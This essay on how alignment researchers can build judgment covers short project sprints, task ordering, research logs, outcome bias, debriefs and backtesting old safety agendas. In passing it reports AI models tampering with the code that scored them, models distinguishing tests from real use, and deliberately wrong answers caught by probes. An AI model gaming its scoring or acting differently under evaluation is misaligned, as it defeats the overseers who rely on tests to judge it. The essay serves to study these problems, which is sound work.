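When Perez evaluates potential collaborators, he gives roughly 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20% to setting the project's direction, with only half of that 20% for high-level direction. He often sets the direction himself when he works with junior people, so these weights describe a good collaborator on his projects better than a good independent researcher. He also thinks most people can do well on his criteria after 6 to 18 months of effort, and says he was still slow at implementing ideas six months into his own research.

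Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, once spent a month on neural networks with a tree-shaped structure because he thought language was tree-shaped and he had no other ideas in machine learning. He spent most of that time fixing the implementation. He now thinks a few small made-up tasks would have exposed the problem much sooner, and that he would have given up more readily if he hadn't believed ideas were scarce. Several short projects can correct that belief, since people who have dropped five ideas and found a sixth are less likely to cling to one.

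By late 2024, Chan no longer actively recommended his advice. Alignment research had become far more empirical by then, and others had written the same advice. Newcomers today may be less likely to need it, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### What to do first

Perez takes the principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts of a project, then often reached a hard part that made the whole plan unworkable. He recommends starting with the parts that are most likely to fail per unit of time. These aren't always the hardest parts, because a long calculation may be hard but very likely to succeed.

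To make this precise, he assumes that a failure can turn up at any moment during the work on a part, at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting through T days without a failure is then e^(−λT). If the part has a chance p of succeeding, this gives

λ = −ln(p) / T

and the researcher does the parts in order from the highest λ to the lowest.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small, cheap language model can catch a larger one sabotaging programming tasks. The project has three parts and fails if any of them fails.

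| Part | Days | Chance of success | λ per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the small model can follow the larger one's long transcripts | 1 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Get the larger model to sabotage tasks in ways that aren't obvious | 3 | 50% | 0.23 |
| Build a set of 500 programming tasks | 10 | 90% | 0.01 |

If each failure shows only at the end of a part, and the researcher works down the table from the top, the project will take 1 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.35 × 10 = 6.6 days on average. Working up from the bottom takes about twice as long, 10 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 13.15 days, and the chance that all three parts succeed is 31.5% either way. The researcher may want to build the tasks first because the final experiment needs them, but they can do the first two parts with a handful of tasks borrowed from a public benchmark.

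When failures show only at the end of a task, the exact rule is to sort by (1 − p)/T instead. Checking whether it helps to swap two neighbouring tasks is enough to prove that sorting works, though Steinhardt thought this case would require comparing every possible order. The two rules disagree only in close cases. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. The first rule starts with the hard task and the second with the easy one, but the expected times differ by only six minutes.

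The probabilities are guesses, and Steinhardt sorts his own into rough groups. He estimates times much more accurately, with an average error of about 30% when he has been practising. To practise, he writes down how long he expects each task to take and then logs how long it took. He says people can improve at this within a few weeks. A learner could score their probability guesses like any other forecast.

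Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year, then completed a project every four months on average once he began working this way. He acknowledges that other changes contributed, and one researcher's recollection isn't enough to separate their effects. The arithmetic is more convincing than his account, but it shows only that the rule saves time. Any improvement in judgment would have to come from seeing more outcomes in the time saved.

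### What goes into a sprint

A sprint needs a question that the learner could plausibly answer within the time limit. Suppose a learner has read that language models refuse harmful requests through a single direction in their internal activity, so removing this direction stops them from refusing. The learner allows five days to find out whether removing it works as well for requests in French as in English.

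They also decide in advance when to stop. If they can't reproduce the English result by the end of the second day, they will give up on the question and pick another. Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and changing problem after two or three dead ends. For longer sprints, he thinks people should seriously consider dropping a project after two days without learning anything. He also thinks they should switch projects at the end of each sprint unless the current one is going very well. But he warns against switching so often that they never learn to get unstuck.

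Nanda doesn't prioritize write-ups for throwaway projects, but a single page is still worth writing because it's hard to describe a result clearly without understanding it. In the French example, the page could give the question, the forecast, the main plot, ten randomly chosen responses from the model and anything still unexplained. Random selection matters because learners who pick their own examples tend to pick ones that fit their conclusion. The sprint ends with a review of the decisions, for which Nanda sets aside at least an hour.

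### Do training programmes show that it works?

Chan developed his advice partly through conversations in 2022 with trainees at MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, and at similar places. A typical trainee had read a few machine learning papers and was trying to combine several newly learned ideas into an ambitious project. Programmes have since begun to teach an alternative to this approach. One course, run by MIT's AI alignment group, MAIA, includes Steinhardt's essay in its recommended reading. By the eighth week, participants should be able to prioritise experiments by how much information they provide, design fast experimental loops, and explain how to judge whether a problem is tractable, neglected or important. Eight weeks is too short, however, to find out whether they judge problems well.

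Hackathons fit a whole project into a weekend, and judges often score the results within days. But the scores are weak feedback on the choice of problem, because experienced safety researchers agreed little about proposals in Baig and colleagues' study.

A list of learning objectives isn't evidence that anyone has met them. It also wouldn't prove much if most of a programme's alumni published papers or got research jobs, because programmes select people who were likely to do so anyway. Comparing one year's trainees with the next year's can mislead too, because other things change in the meantime. Nanda noticed that his MATS trainees had become much better within six months, and he attributes a good part of the change to better language models for coding. A programme that switched to short projects in those six months could easily have attributed the improvement to the switch.

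To find out, a programme could randomly assign its trainees to three two-week projects or one six-week project, then have judges who don't know who was in which group rate the trainees' next proposals. It would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Most cohorts are too small for that, so several programmes would have to pool their trainees.

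### Eggs and advertisements

The closest controlled experiments come from design research, where a project can last an hour. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints* (2009), Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer gave 28 students 25 minutes to design a container that would protect a falling egg. Half of the students, chosen at random, got a carton of eggs and were encouraged to test their designs at four set times, while the other half couldn't test anything. Everyone then had 15 minutes to build a final version.

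The containers from students who had tested survived drops of 6.1 feet on average, compared with 3.3 feet for the others. With so few students, the true advantage could be anywhere from under half a foot to about five feet. Students new to the exercise who could test reached 4.3 feet, slightly better than the 3.8 feet reached by students who had done it before but couldn't test.

Testing didn't always teach people what was wrong. One student held his egg in a square wooden frame, and the egg broke when he dropped it from one foot. He never worked out that the wood was jabbing into the egg, so he added a platform and a parachute but kept the frame, and his designs kept failing. A researcher can make the same mistake by running ten quick experiments that change everything except the part that causes the failure.

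The next experiment varied the timing of feedback. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, had 33 people design web advertisements for a magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, with the same total time and the same amount of criticism. The serial group got criticism after each draft. The parallel group made three drafts before getting any criticism, then two more before the second round.

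| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million times shown | 445 | 398 |
| Rating by clients and advertising professionals (out of 50) | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of a person's designs (higher is more alike) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence at the task (20-point scale) | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| People who took the criticism as negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

The difference in clicks could be due to chance. Dow and colleagues report that it was statistically significant, but the campaign received only 501 clicks in total, and a simple test on the totals suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Still, the parallel group probably did do somewhat better, since the ratings and the difference in variety also favor it.

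If so, slower feedback is sometimes better. The serial group got feedback on each draft immediately and tended to keep refining the same idea. The parallel group waited longer but could compare the criticisms of three designs. Dow and colleagues suggest that this comparison helped people see which principles mattered, and that a delay may encourage people to reflect instead of relying on the next comment. An alignment researcher could imitate this by spending a day on each of three rival ideas before showing any of them to a mentor.

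Murphy, Floresca and colleagues (2022) objected in *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* that the parallel group had also improved its designs through rounds of expert advice. They added that an earlier comparison of parallel and serial designs in the egg-drop task had found no difference, probably because a bit of loose tape could ruin a good design. In their own engineering competition, novices learned only from testing what they had built, without expert feedback. Those who developed designs in parallel again did better, explored more widely and became more confident. When surveyed afterwards, they seemed largely unaware of these benefits, so learners may not be able to tell from experience which way of working suits them.

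These results support testing early and comparing several ideas before refining one. They are weaker evidence about project length, since everyone in each experiment had the same amount of time for a single task. The experiments also measured the quality of the final design but didn't test whether participants did better on a different task a month later. Participants were given their goal, either an unbroken egg or more clicks, so they didn't practise deciding what to measure, which alignment researchers must often do.

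### What a sprint leaves out

A two-week project can show whether an idea produces anything in that time, but whether it was worth pursuing for the sake of future systems would be just as unclear after six months. Short projects therefore give a lot of practice in tactical judgment and little in strategic judgment. Perez calls project selection important but explicitly leaves it out of his advice, and beginners who follow Nanda's advice at first work on problems that someone else has picked. Later sprints do help with one part of choosing, because someone who starts 25 projects a year will see many kinds of ideas prove unworkable.

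Short projects may also teach a researcher something false. Suppose half of the good ideas in an area show promise within two weeks and the other half take two months. A researcher who always switches after two weeks will drop all the slow ideas before they show promise, and could conclude after a year that such ideas are bad. Some important questions in alignment are inherently slow to answer, such as whether a model's honesty survives months of further training, or whether people who work with a model every day gradually stop checking its answers.

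Small experiments can also mislead. Replying to Chan, the researcher Scott Emmons warned that improvements to neural networks on toy examples often fail to carry over to real ones. He would spend almost no time on toy versions of an empirical idea and instead run the simplest informative test on realistic tasks. Chan accepted that toy results alone aren't enough. For a learner, this means using a small dataset or a method that needs few resources, but keeping the kind of model and behaviour that the question is about.

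A failed sprint, even a well-designed one, is weak evidence against a broad approach. Steinhardt says a failed attempt may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an approach, so "I tried it and it didn't work" is usually too strong a conclusion. He asks why the attempt failed, and whether similar attempts would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising they all had the same flaw, although he'd had the data to see it within a couple of weeks. Starting another sprint straight away would have made this worse.

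Theoretical work fits sprints least well, because much of it consists of finding the right definitions, and there may be nothing to test until someone has them. Still, parts of it can get fast feedback. Steinhardt recommends looking for counterexamples, solving simplified cases and running simulations before trying to prove anything. Suppose a theorist defines an honest AI system as one that never states what it believes to be false. They could notice in an afternoon that such a system can still deceive people by choosing which truths to mention. Repairing the definition might take a year, so a rule to drop any project that has produced nothing after two weeks would end the work too early.

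### Mixing short and long

Learners can mix project lengths, and Nanda expects people to end up with longer projects. A learner with six months could spend four weeks on projects of a few days, eight weeks on four two-week sprints, and the remaining 14 weeks continuing whichever sprint looked best. If one idea in five deserves a long project, four sprints have a 59% chance of including at least one, compared with 20% for a single idea picked at random. This helps even learners whose judgment doesn't improve, provided that they can recognise a good idea after two weeks, so better results from short projects don't prove better judgment.

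A learner who worries about missing slow ideas could reserve one sprint in four for an idea they don't expect to produce results within two weeks, and judge it by whether the first obstacle could be overcome. Olah's suggestion of watching what becomes of untried ideas would also work for slow ideas they dropped.

Long projects can have early tests too. Suppose a year-long project needs a way to detect what a model believes, and then a way to train the model to report those beliefs. The detector is the hard part, but the researcher can put it off by first testing the training on simple facts that the model clearly knows. If the training fails even with this help, the researcher has avoided months of work on the detector. Steinhardt calls this measuring a ceiling, because it shows how well the method could work if the missing part were perfect. If the training succeeds, he would keep using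 this shortcut only while the detector isn't the main doubt about the project. Here it probably is, so the researcher should work on the detector next and set a date by which it has to work better than simply asking the model.

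## Do research logs and project retrospectives help?

A written record makes it harder for a researcher to ignore a deadline for dropping an approach, and helps them remember months later why they carried on. Studies of soldiers, medical staff and other trainees suggest that people do better after a structured review of a recent performance. But those reviews generally used a second person or an objective recording, and nobody seems to have tested whether researchers who keep records on their own develop better judgment.

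### Three kinds of record

A researcher can keep a research log, a decision journal and a retrospective in one document, but writes them at different times and for different purposes.

| Record | When to write it | What goes in it |
|---|---|---|
| Research log | Every working day | The question, what the researcher ran (with code version and settings), the result, anything surprising, the next step |
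| Decision journal | Before committing a week or more of work | The options, the reasons for choosing one, the expected result with a probability, what would change the researcher's mind, a review date |
| Retrospective | At the end of a project or phase | What the researcher expected, what happened, what went well and why, what to improve and how, one change to try next time |

A research log is mostly a memory aid. If a result from March looks wrong in June, the researcher can look up which settings produced it. The log seldom records why the researcher chose that experiment over another, because the reasons seemed obvious at the time, and a decision journal is meant to record those reasons.

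Most of the retrospective's fields come from the after-action review, which the US military has used for decades to help people learn from exercises. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, gives much the same list. Nanda recommends keeping a log and reviewing it regularly, perhaps weekly. He asks what worked, what was surprising, and how the results should change one's understanding of the subject.

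### A failing project, reviewed three months later

Suppose a researcher wants to detect when a language model gives wrong answers on purpose. They train a linear probe on the model's internal activity. After six weeks, the probe is right 93% of the time on prompts like its training examples but only 61% of the time on new kinds of prompt, where guessing would get 50%. On 2 March, the researcher makes this entry in their decision journal:

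| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | (a) Stop and write up the negative result. (b) Spend four more weeks training the probe on more varied prompts. (c) Have a second language model read the answers and judge which are deliberately wrong. |
| Choice | (b) |
| Reasons | The training data has only three prompt templates, so the probe may have learned their wording. More variety fixed this in an earlier project. |
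| Expected result | 50% chance of at least 80% accuracy on new prompts by 30 March |
| What would change my mind | Stop if doubling the number of templates adds less than 5 points |
| Review date | 1 June |

Doubling the templates takes a week and raises accuracy by two points, to 63%. The researcher carries on anyway. They lose two weeks in April to a bug in a labelling script, and by late May the probe has reached 68%. They then try option (c), which takes an afternoon and reaches 84%.

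On 1 June, the researcher asks Nanda's question about whether luck, execution or judgment explains the result. Luck may explain why more varied prompts didn't work. The researcher had given the plan only a 50% chance of working and had sensibly begun with a one-week test. The bug was a mistake in execution, but fixing it sooner would have saved only two weeks and left the probe just as inaccurate.

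The mistakes that wasted a lot of time were in judgment. On 2 March, the researcher put off a test that would have taken an afternoon, without giving a reason. The test would have shown that their definition of success was wrong, because a probe with 80% accuracy would still be worse than a much simpler method. On 9 March, they ignored their own stopping rule and lost about eleven weeks.

Without the entry, the researcher might well have blamed the bug, which is the least embarrassing explanation. They might also have forgotten that they had a stopping rule.

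### Judging a decision by its result

Suppose the probe had reached 90% in April. The researcher would probably have felt justified in persisting, even though they had ignored the same stopping rule and skipped the same test. This is outcome bias. It can occur without hindsight bias, since someone can remember the odds accurately and still think worse of a gamble because it lost.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that people rated a decision higher when it turned out well, even though they had been told the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the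 decision 0.85 on average when they read that the man had survived and −0.05 when they read that he had died.

Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. The rest of the time they gave equal ratings, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have affected their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes.

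The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

People also judged the man by the outcome of a gamble he had turned down. When he took the safe $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a researcher who turns down an idea and then sees another group succeed with it may decide they were wrong to turn it down, even if it had been a long shot.

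These experiments were small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first one with 692 people, found the bias again.

Outcomes can sometimes help in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if nobody knows what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that they had reason to expect one. Researchers looking back without notes often can't recall what they knew when they made their own decisions. A journal entry records it, so they don't have to guess from how things turned out.

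The students were biased even when they thought they shouldn't be, so the entry alone may not be enough. A safer method is to show a colleague the entry without the outcome and ask what they would have done. A colleague shown the 2 March entry might have asked why option (c) had to wait, and would have been just as likely to ask if the probe had later succeeded.

### Do structured reviews improve performance?

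*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples from 31 studies of debriefs, also called after-action reviews. On average, performance was about two-thirds of a standard deviation better with a debrief than without one (d = 0.67). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with a debrief would do better than 75% of people without one. Leaving out three studies with unusually large effects lowered d to 0.54. Debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average, and longer ones didn't work noticeably better.

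Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the effect as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th, so they don't mean that people got a quarter more work done.

*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) pooled 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.79. But it counted several kinds of training outcome, which according to QIC-WD included attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence, so the 0.67 is the better guide to performance.

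The tasks studied included resuscitating a simulated newborn, navigating on foot, running a day's production in a factory, making business decisions in an exercise and talking to patients about suicidal thoughts. Most of the rigorous studies took place in training. Trainees could usually see fairly soon how they had done and try something similar, as a researcher can when debugging code or designing a small experiment. The studies are weaker evidence about choosing projects, where feedback is much slower.

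Many of the studies also didn't randomly assign people to debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli acknowledge that this makes it harder to be sure the debriefs caused the improvement, although studies with and without separate control groups gave similar results.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded private diaries and self-reflection, which is the main difficulty in applying their results to someone working alone. They counted a review as a debrief only if it drew on several team members' views or at least one outside source, such as an observer or a video. Among the reviews that qualified, those without a facilitator had an effect of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for those with one. The lower figure comes from just two small samples, so the difference could be due to chance.

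Keiser and Arthur are more encouraging about self-led reviews, which they found were among the most effective when combined with objective records of the performance. QIC-WD adds that individuals did better when an expert led the review, and that records mattered less then. A researcher without a mentor should therefore work from saved plots, code history and journal entries instead of memory. These provide some of the information a soldier or nurse gets from a video, but they won't reveal options the researcher never considered.

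### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Most people hold a retrospective when something has gone wrong. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether it helps to review successes too. They studied 98 soldiers in two companies of an elite Israeli unit who were learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorised a route, then spent several hours trying to find about five points along it as quickly as possible without a map. A commander reviewed each exercise one-on-one with the soldier for about 14 minutes.

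In the second week, commanders in one company asked only about problems, as usual, while commanders in the other also asked which decisions had led to successes. Both companies improved, and their average scores didn't differ significantly, but the company that also reviewed its successes improved faster over the week.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The difference in the rate of improvement was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). The army let Ellis and Davidi assign only whole companies, which trained a week apart under different commanders, so something other than the reviews could explain the difference. The army also rejected a group with no reviews, so the study can't show how much reviews helped compared with having none.

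The study's idea still makes sense for research. Ellis and Davidi interviewed ten soldiers from each company and found that they initially explained their failures more fully than their successes. The gap closed over later interviews. People tend to look for causes when something goes wrong, but a success may also contain mistakes or depend on luck. If a probe scores 97% on its first test, the researcher should ask what else could produce that score. For instance, the deliberately wrong answers might all be shorter than the honest ones, and the probe might be detecting length.

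A reasonable habit is to choose which projects to review before knowing how they turn out, for example by reviewing every third one. Otherwise the researcher will learn a lot about their failures but repeat any bad decisions that happened to work.

### Does reflection work without a second person?

The most relevant paper is probably *Learning by Thinking* (2014), in which Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues report ten experiments with 4,340 people. They conclude that, after some initial practice, reflecting on it can help more than further practice. They found the largest benefits for people early in learning a task.

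But this is weak support at present. The paper is a working paper, last revised in 2023, on the online repository SSRN. One of its co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of academic fraud in other work, which she denies. Seadle recounts in *The Many Co-Authors Project* that one researcher responded by auditing every paper she had written with Gino. The website Many Co-Authors collects information on the data behind Gino's joint papers, but it publishes co-authors' answers without checking them. None of this shows that the reflection experiments are wrong, but it would be unwise to rely on them until others have repeated them.

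There seem to be no published randomized trials of whether keeping a decision journal helps researchers, investors or managers make better decisions. The case for journals depends on experiments on outcome bias and memory, which show that people judge past decisions badly. It's plausible that someone who sees their past decisions more accurately will make better ones, but nobody has tested this.

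### Imagining the failure first

A premortem moves part of the retrospective to the start of a project. Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, described the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). Team members hear the plan, imagine that the project has already failed, and spend a few minutes writing down why. They then share their reasons and improve the plan. One person can do this too. In a premortem on 2 March, the researcher might have written "a simpler method turned out to work better" and tried option (c) that afternoon.

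Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but their paper, *Back to the Future* (1989), supports the weaker claim that people give more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as only possible. Placing the event in the past instead of the future made little difference. Mitchell and colleagues counted and classified the reasons but didn't test whether the reasons were correct or whether anyone's project went better.

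In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing pros and cons. That would help a researcher who is too attached to an idea. But a method that lowered confidence in good and bad plans equally wouldn't make it easier to choose between them.

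A premortem takes ten minutes, so it may be worth doing even on this evidence. It's more likely to help if the researcher turns the most plausible reason for failure into an early test or a stopping rule in their journal.

### Plausible lessons that are wrong

After one failed project, almost any explanation can sound convincing. The researcher in the example might conclude that probes don't work on new prompts, that they should have used more templates, or that they lack persistence. Ellis and Davidi warn that people reviewing their own experience tend to overlook information that contradicts their beliefs, and may draw irrelevant or misleading lessons as a result. In their view, a review helps partly because it confronts people with someone else's account of the same events, which a person reviewing alone doesn't get.

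A single result also carries little information. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether "keep going if the probe works on familiar prompts" is a good rule. They think it's equally likely to be a good rule, which leads to success half the time, or a bad one, which leads to success a quarter of the time. After one failure, the probability that it's a bad rule rises only from 50% to 60%:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

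After five failures in a row, it would be 88% if the five cases were similar and independent. Baron and Hershey likewise say that outcomes can teach people about probabilities only over a series of similar decisions. A decision journal lets the researcher find such a series. After a year, they could collect every entry in which they chose to continue a struggling project and count how many of those projects recovered.

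Some lessons from a single project are safer to draw because they don't depend on how it turned out. For example, if an afternoon's test might have made twelve weeks of work unnecessary, it was worth running first, whatever the result. But one project with one model is poor evidence for a general claim such as "probes don't work on new prompts." The researcher should record that claim as a guess to test, or ask someone who has trained many probes.

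Even a correct lesson is useless if nobody acts on it. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before, and realised with horror that the team was discovering the same mistakes again. It's better to end a retrospective with one change to how the team or researcher works than with ten observations. In the example, the researcher could add "What is the simplest method, and how well does it do?" to the form they fill in before every project, then check after five projects whether the answer had ever changed their plan.

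### The time it takes

A researcher who spends five minutes a day on the log, fifteen minutes a week on a journal entry and an hour every two weeks on a retrospective spends 70 minutes a week in total, or about a week and a half of full-time work a year. Avoiding one two-week mistake a year would save more time than that. But the researcher in the example ignored a written stopping rule that would have saved eleven weeks, and nobody knows how often records prevent mistakes like this.

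It makes sense to cut the parts that take too much time for the benefit they bring. Most experiments need only a line or two in the log, and a decision that the researcher can reverse tomorrow doesn't need a journal entry. Long narrative retrospectives are also hard to justify, given that the average debrief in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's studies took 18 minutes. The entry written before a large commitment is worth keeping, because nobody can write it honestly after learning the result. Putting its review date in a calendar takes a few seconds and makes the stopping rule a little harder to ignore.

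## Can one test one's judgment on past alignment research?

A researcher who writes down why they chose an agenda may wait years to learn whether the reasons were good. In a backtest, the learner takes an old agenda, predicts what became of it from what was known when it was proposed, and looks up the answer the same afternoon. Few other exercises give such quick feedback on strategic questions. But most learners already know what happened to the famous agendas, and few others have a well-documented history.

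### How to run a backtest

1. Choose a dated paper or post whose later history you don't know well.
2. Read only what existed at that date: the first version, the work it cites, and comments from the same few weeks.
3. Turn its claims into five or six questions, each with a deadline and a rule that someone else could use to settle it.
4. Give each question a probability and a reason. Also write down whether you would have spent a year on this agenda, and what you would have tried first.
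5. Read what followed and settle the questions.
6. Work out the Brier score. Then go back over your reasons and mark the ones that were sound given what people knew at the time.

The extra decision in step 4 matters because a learner can accurately predict how an agenda will turn out and still not know whether they should have joined it. The last step guards against outcome bias.

### Tools that hide the answers

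Forecasters already practise this way on world events. *Introducing Pastcasting* describes a website where users forecast resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open as if from an earlier date. Its search engine returns only pages from before that date and can fetch archived copies in case a page has since changed. Users can skip questions whose answers they know. *Quantified Intuitions* presents the tool as one of several exercises in putting numbers on beliefs.

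Users score points by beating the crowd's forecast from the time. In its simplest form, the score is

ln(p / c)

where p is the probability the user gave to what actually happened and c is the probability the crowd gave it. If the crowd said 60% and the user said 80%, the user gains 0.29 when the event happens and loses 0.69 when it doesn't. Copying the crowd scores zero. Alignment agendas seldom come with an old crowd forecast, so a learner needs a colleague's answers or a base rate for comparison.

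Hiding the answers is hard. A commenter on *Introducing Pastcasting* noticed an apparent leak in 2 of the 30 questions they examined. Another user found that present-day knowledge affected their starting guesses in odd ways. For instance, they knew an event had happened but not that it came after the deadline. That user also couldn't tell whether the tool improved their skill more than ordinary forecasting would.

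*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version for AI agents, with 1,417 past questions and a frozen collection of 15 million documents to search. It can detect differences in accuracy as small as 0.004 on the Brier score. FutureSearch, the company that developed it, reports that the rankings of AI systems on past questions track their rankings on live ones. This is some evidence that backtests and real forecasts measure the same skill, but it comes from the developer and concerns AI systems, which remember last year's news only from their training.

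Neither tool covers research agendas. Chen and colleagues' questions about fine-tuning are closer to alignment, but they test tactical judgment. A learner who wants to practise judging agendas therefore has to write their own questions.

### A 2016 agenda in six questions

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

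- *side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest route
- *reward hacking*: it shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess
- *scalable oversight*: nobody has time to check its work in detail
- *safe exploration*: it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet
- *distributional shift*: it uses factory cleaning methods in an office

The paper suits a backtest because it also proposes solutions and experiments, which gives a learner many claims to check against later work. The forecasts below are invented examples of what a learner might predict after reading nothing published later than June 2016.

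| | Question | Forecast | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By the end of 2018, will anyone publish a set of test environments covering at least three of the five problems? | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 2 | By mid-2020, will a public list hold at least 40 examples of AI systems gaming their objectives? | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 3 | By the end of 2018, will an agent learn Atari games from human judgments of less than 5% of its play? | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
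| 4 | By the end of 2020, will one general penalty for side effects work on a task outside games and simulations? | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| 5 | By the end of 2022, will a developer release a general-purpose product trained on a reward learned from human judgments? | 0.2 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 6 | By the end of 2025, will anyone publish evidence that AI systems can often tell when they are being tested? | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |

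*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) settles the first question. It introduced a set of small grid worlds that test for side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration, among other things. Standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests where that reward left out something the designers cared about. The paper calls this unsurprising, since the algorithms had no mechanism for handling such problems.

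The second question comes from the expectation in the 2016 paper that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. A public list of examples had 30 entries in April 2018 and had gained 20 more by the time its author looked back on it. But the question is badly designed, because a list can grow when more people look for examples, even if systems cheat no more often. Better evidence came in June 2025, when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that some of the newest models tampered with the code that scored them.

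Christiano and colleagues settled the third question in 2017 with an agent that learned from human comparisons of less than 1% of its behaviour. Christiano and Amodei had both worked on the 2016 paper, so they were partly fulfilling their own prediction. This is common with research agendas, so a backtest should consider who intends to do the work and how able they are.

The learner could have done better on the fourth question from the paper alone. Amodei and colleagues explain that a penalty on any change from the starting state would make a robot resist other people's changes too. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing doesn't fully solve this, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. These were reasons to expect slow progress. Four years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020)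 was still testing a new penalty in gridworlds, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) credited another method with avoiding side effects only "to some degree".

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, settles the fifth question because it was trained with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The sixth question comes from a suggestion that researchers plant a tempting flaw as a "trip wire" and watch for agents that exploit it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognize the trap. In 2025 Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance.

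The learner's Brier score is 0.298, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The last two questions account for 63% of the error. On the fifth question, they might have reasoned that learned rewards would stay in games because robots are hard to train. They may have been right about robots, but learned rewards spread to chatbots first, and little that anyone could read in June 2016 suggested that would happen. So the lesson is probably to be less confident about what will happen six or nine years ahead.

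Five of the six answers are yes, which suggests that hindsight shaped the questions. Someone who knows what happened tends to ask about things that happened, so a reader can guess the answers from the questions. A learner has to write the questions before reading any later work. Anyone who has read the table above can no longer use this paper as a fair test, at least on these six points.

A second exercise, drawn from the same paper, suffers less from this problem. Amodei and colleagues list ten possible defences against reward hacking, including capping the reward, combining several rewards, hiding from the agent how its reward works, and setting trip wires. A learner can rank all ten by how much they think researchers went on to use them, then search for what became of each. Most are obscure enough that the learner won't already know the outcome.

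### Debate and sparse autoencoders

*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers in front of a human judge, so that people could supervise AI on questions they couldn't answer alone. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A learner in 2018 could have asked whether debate would help judges in experiments, whether anyone would find a reliable way for the liar to win, and whether a leading developer would use debate to train its main models by 2026.

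The answer to the first two questions turned out to be yes. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But Barnes and Christiano had reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that the honest debater can't find the mistake in it, even knowing there is one.

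Much of the later work has been theoretical. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) offered a framework for studying the central claim instead of assuming it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new rules to address complicated dishonest arguments. Experiments also continued. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), one language model argued for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and another for the most tempting wrong one. As of 2026, there seems to be no public sign that a leading developer trains its main models with debate, so it is still a research programme after eight years.

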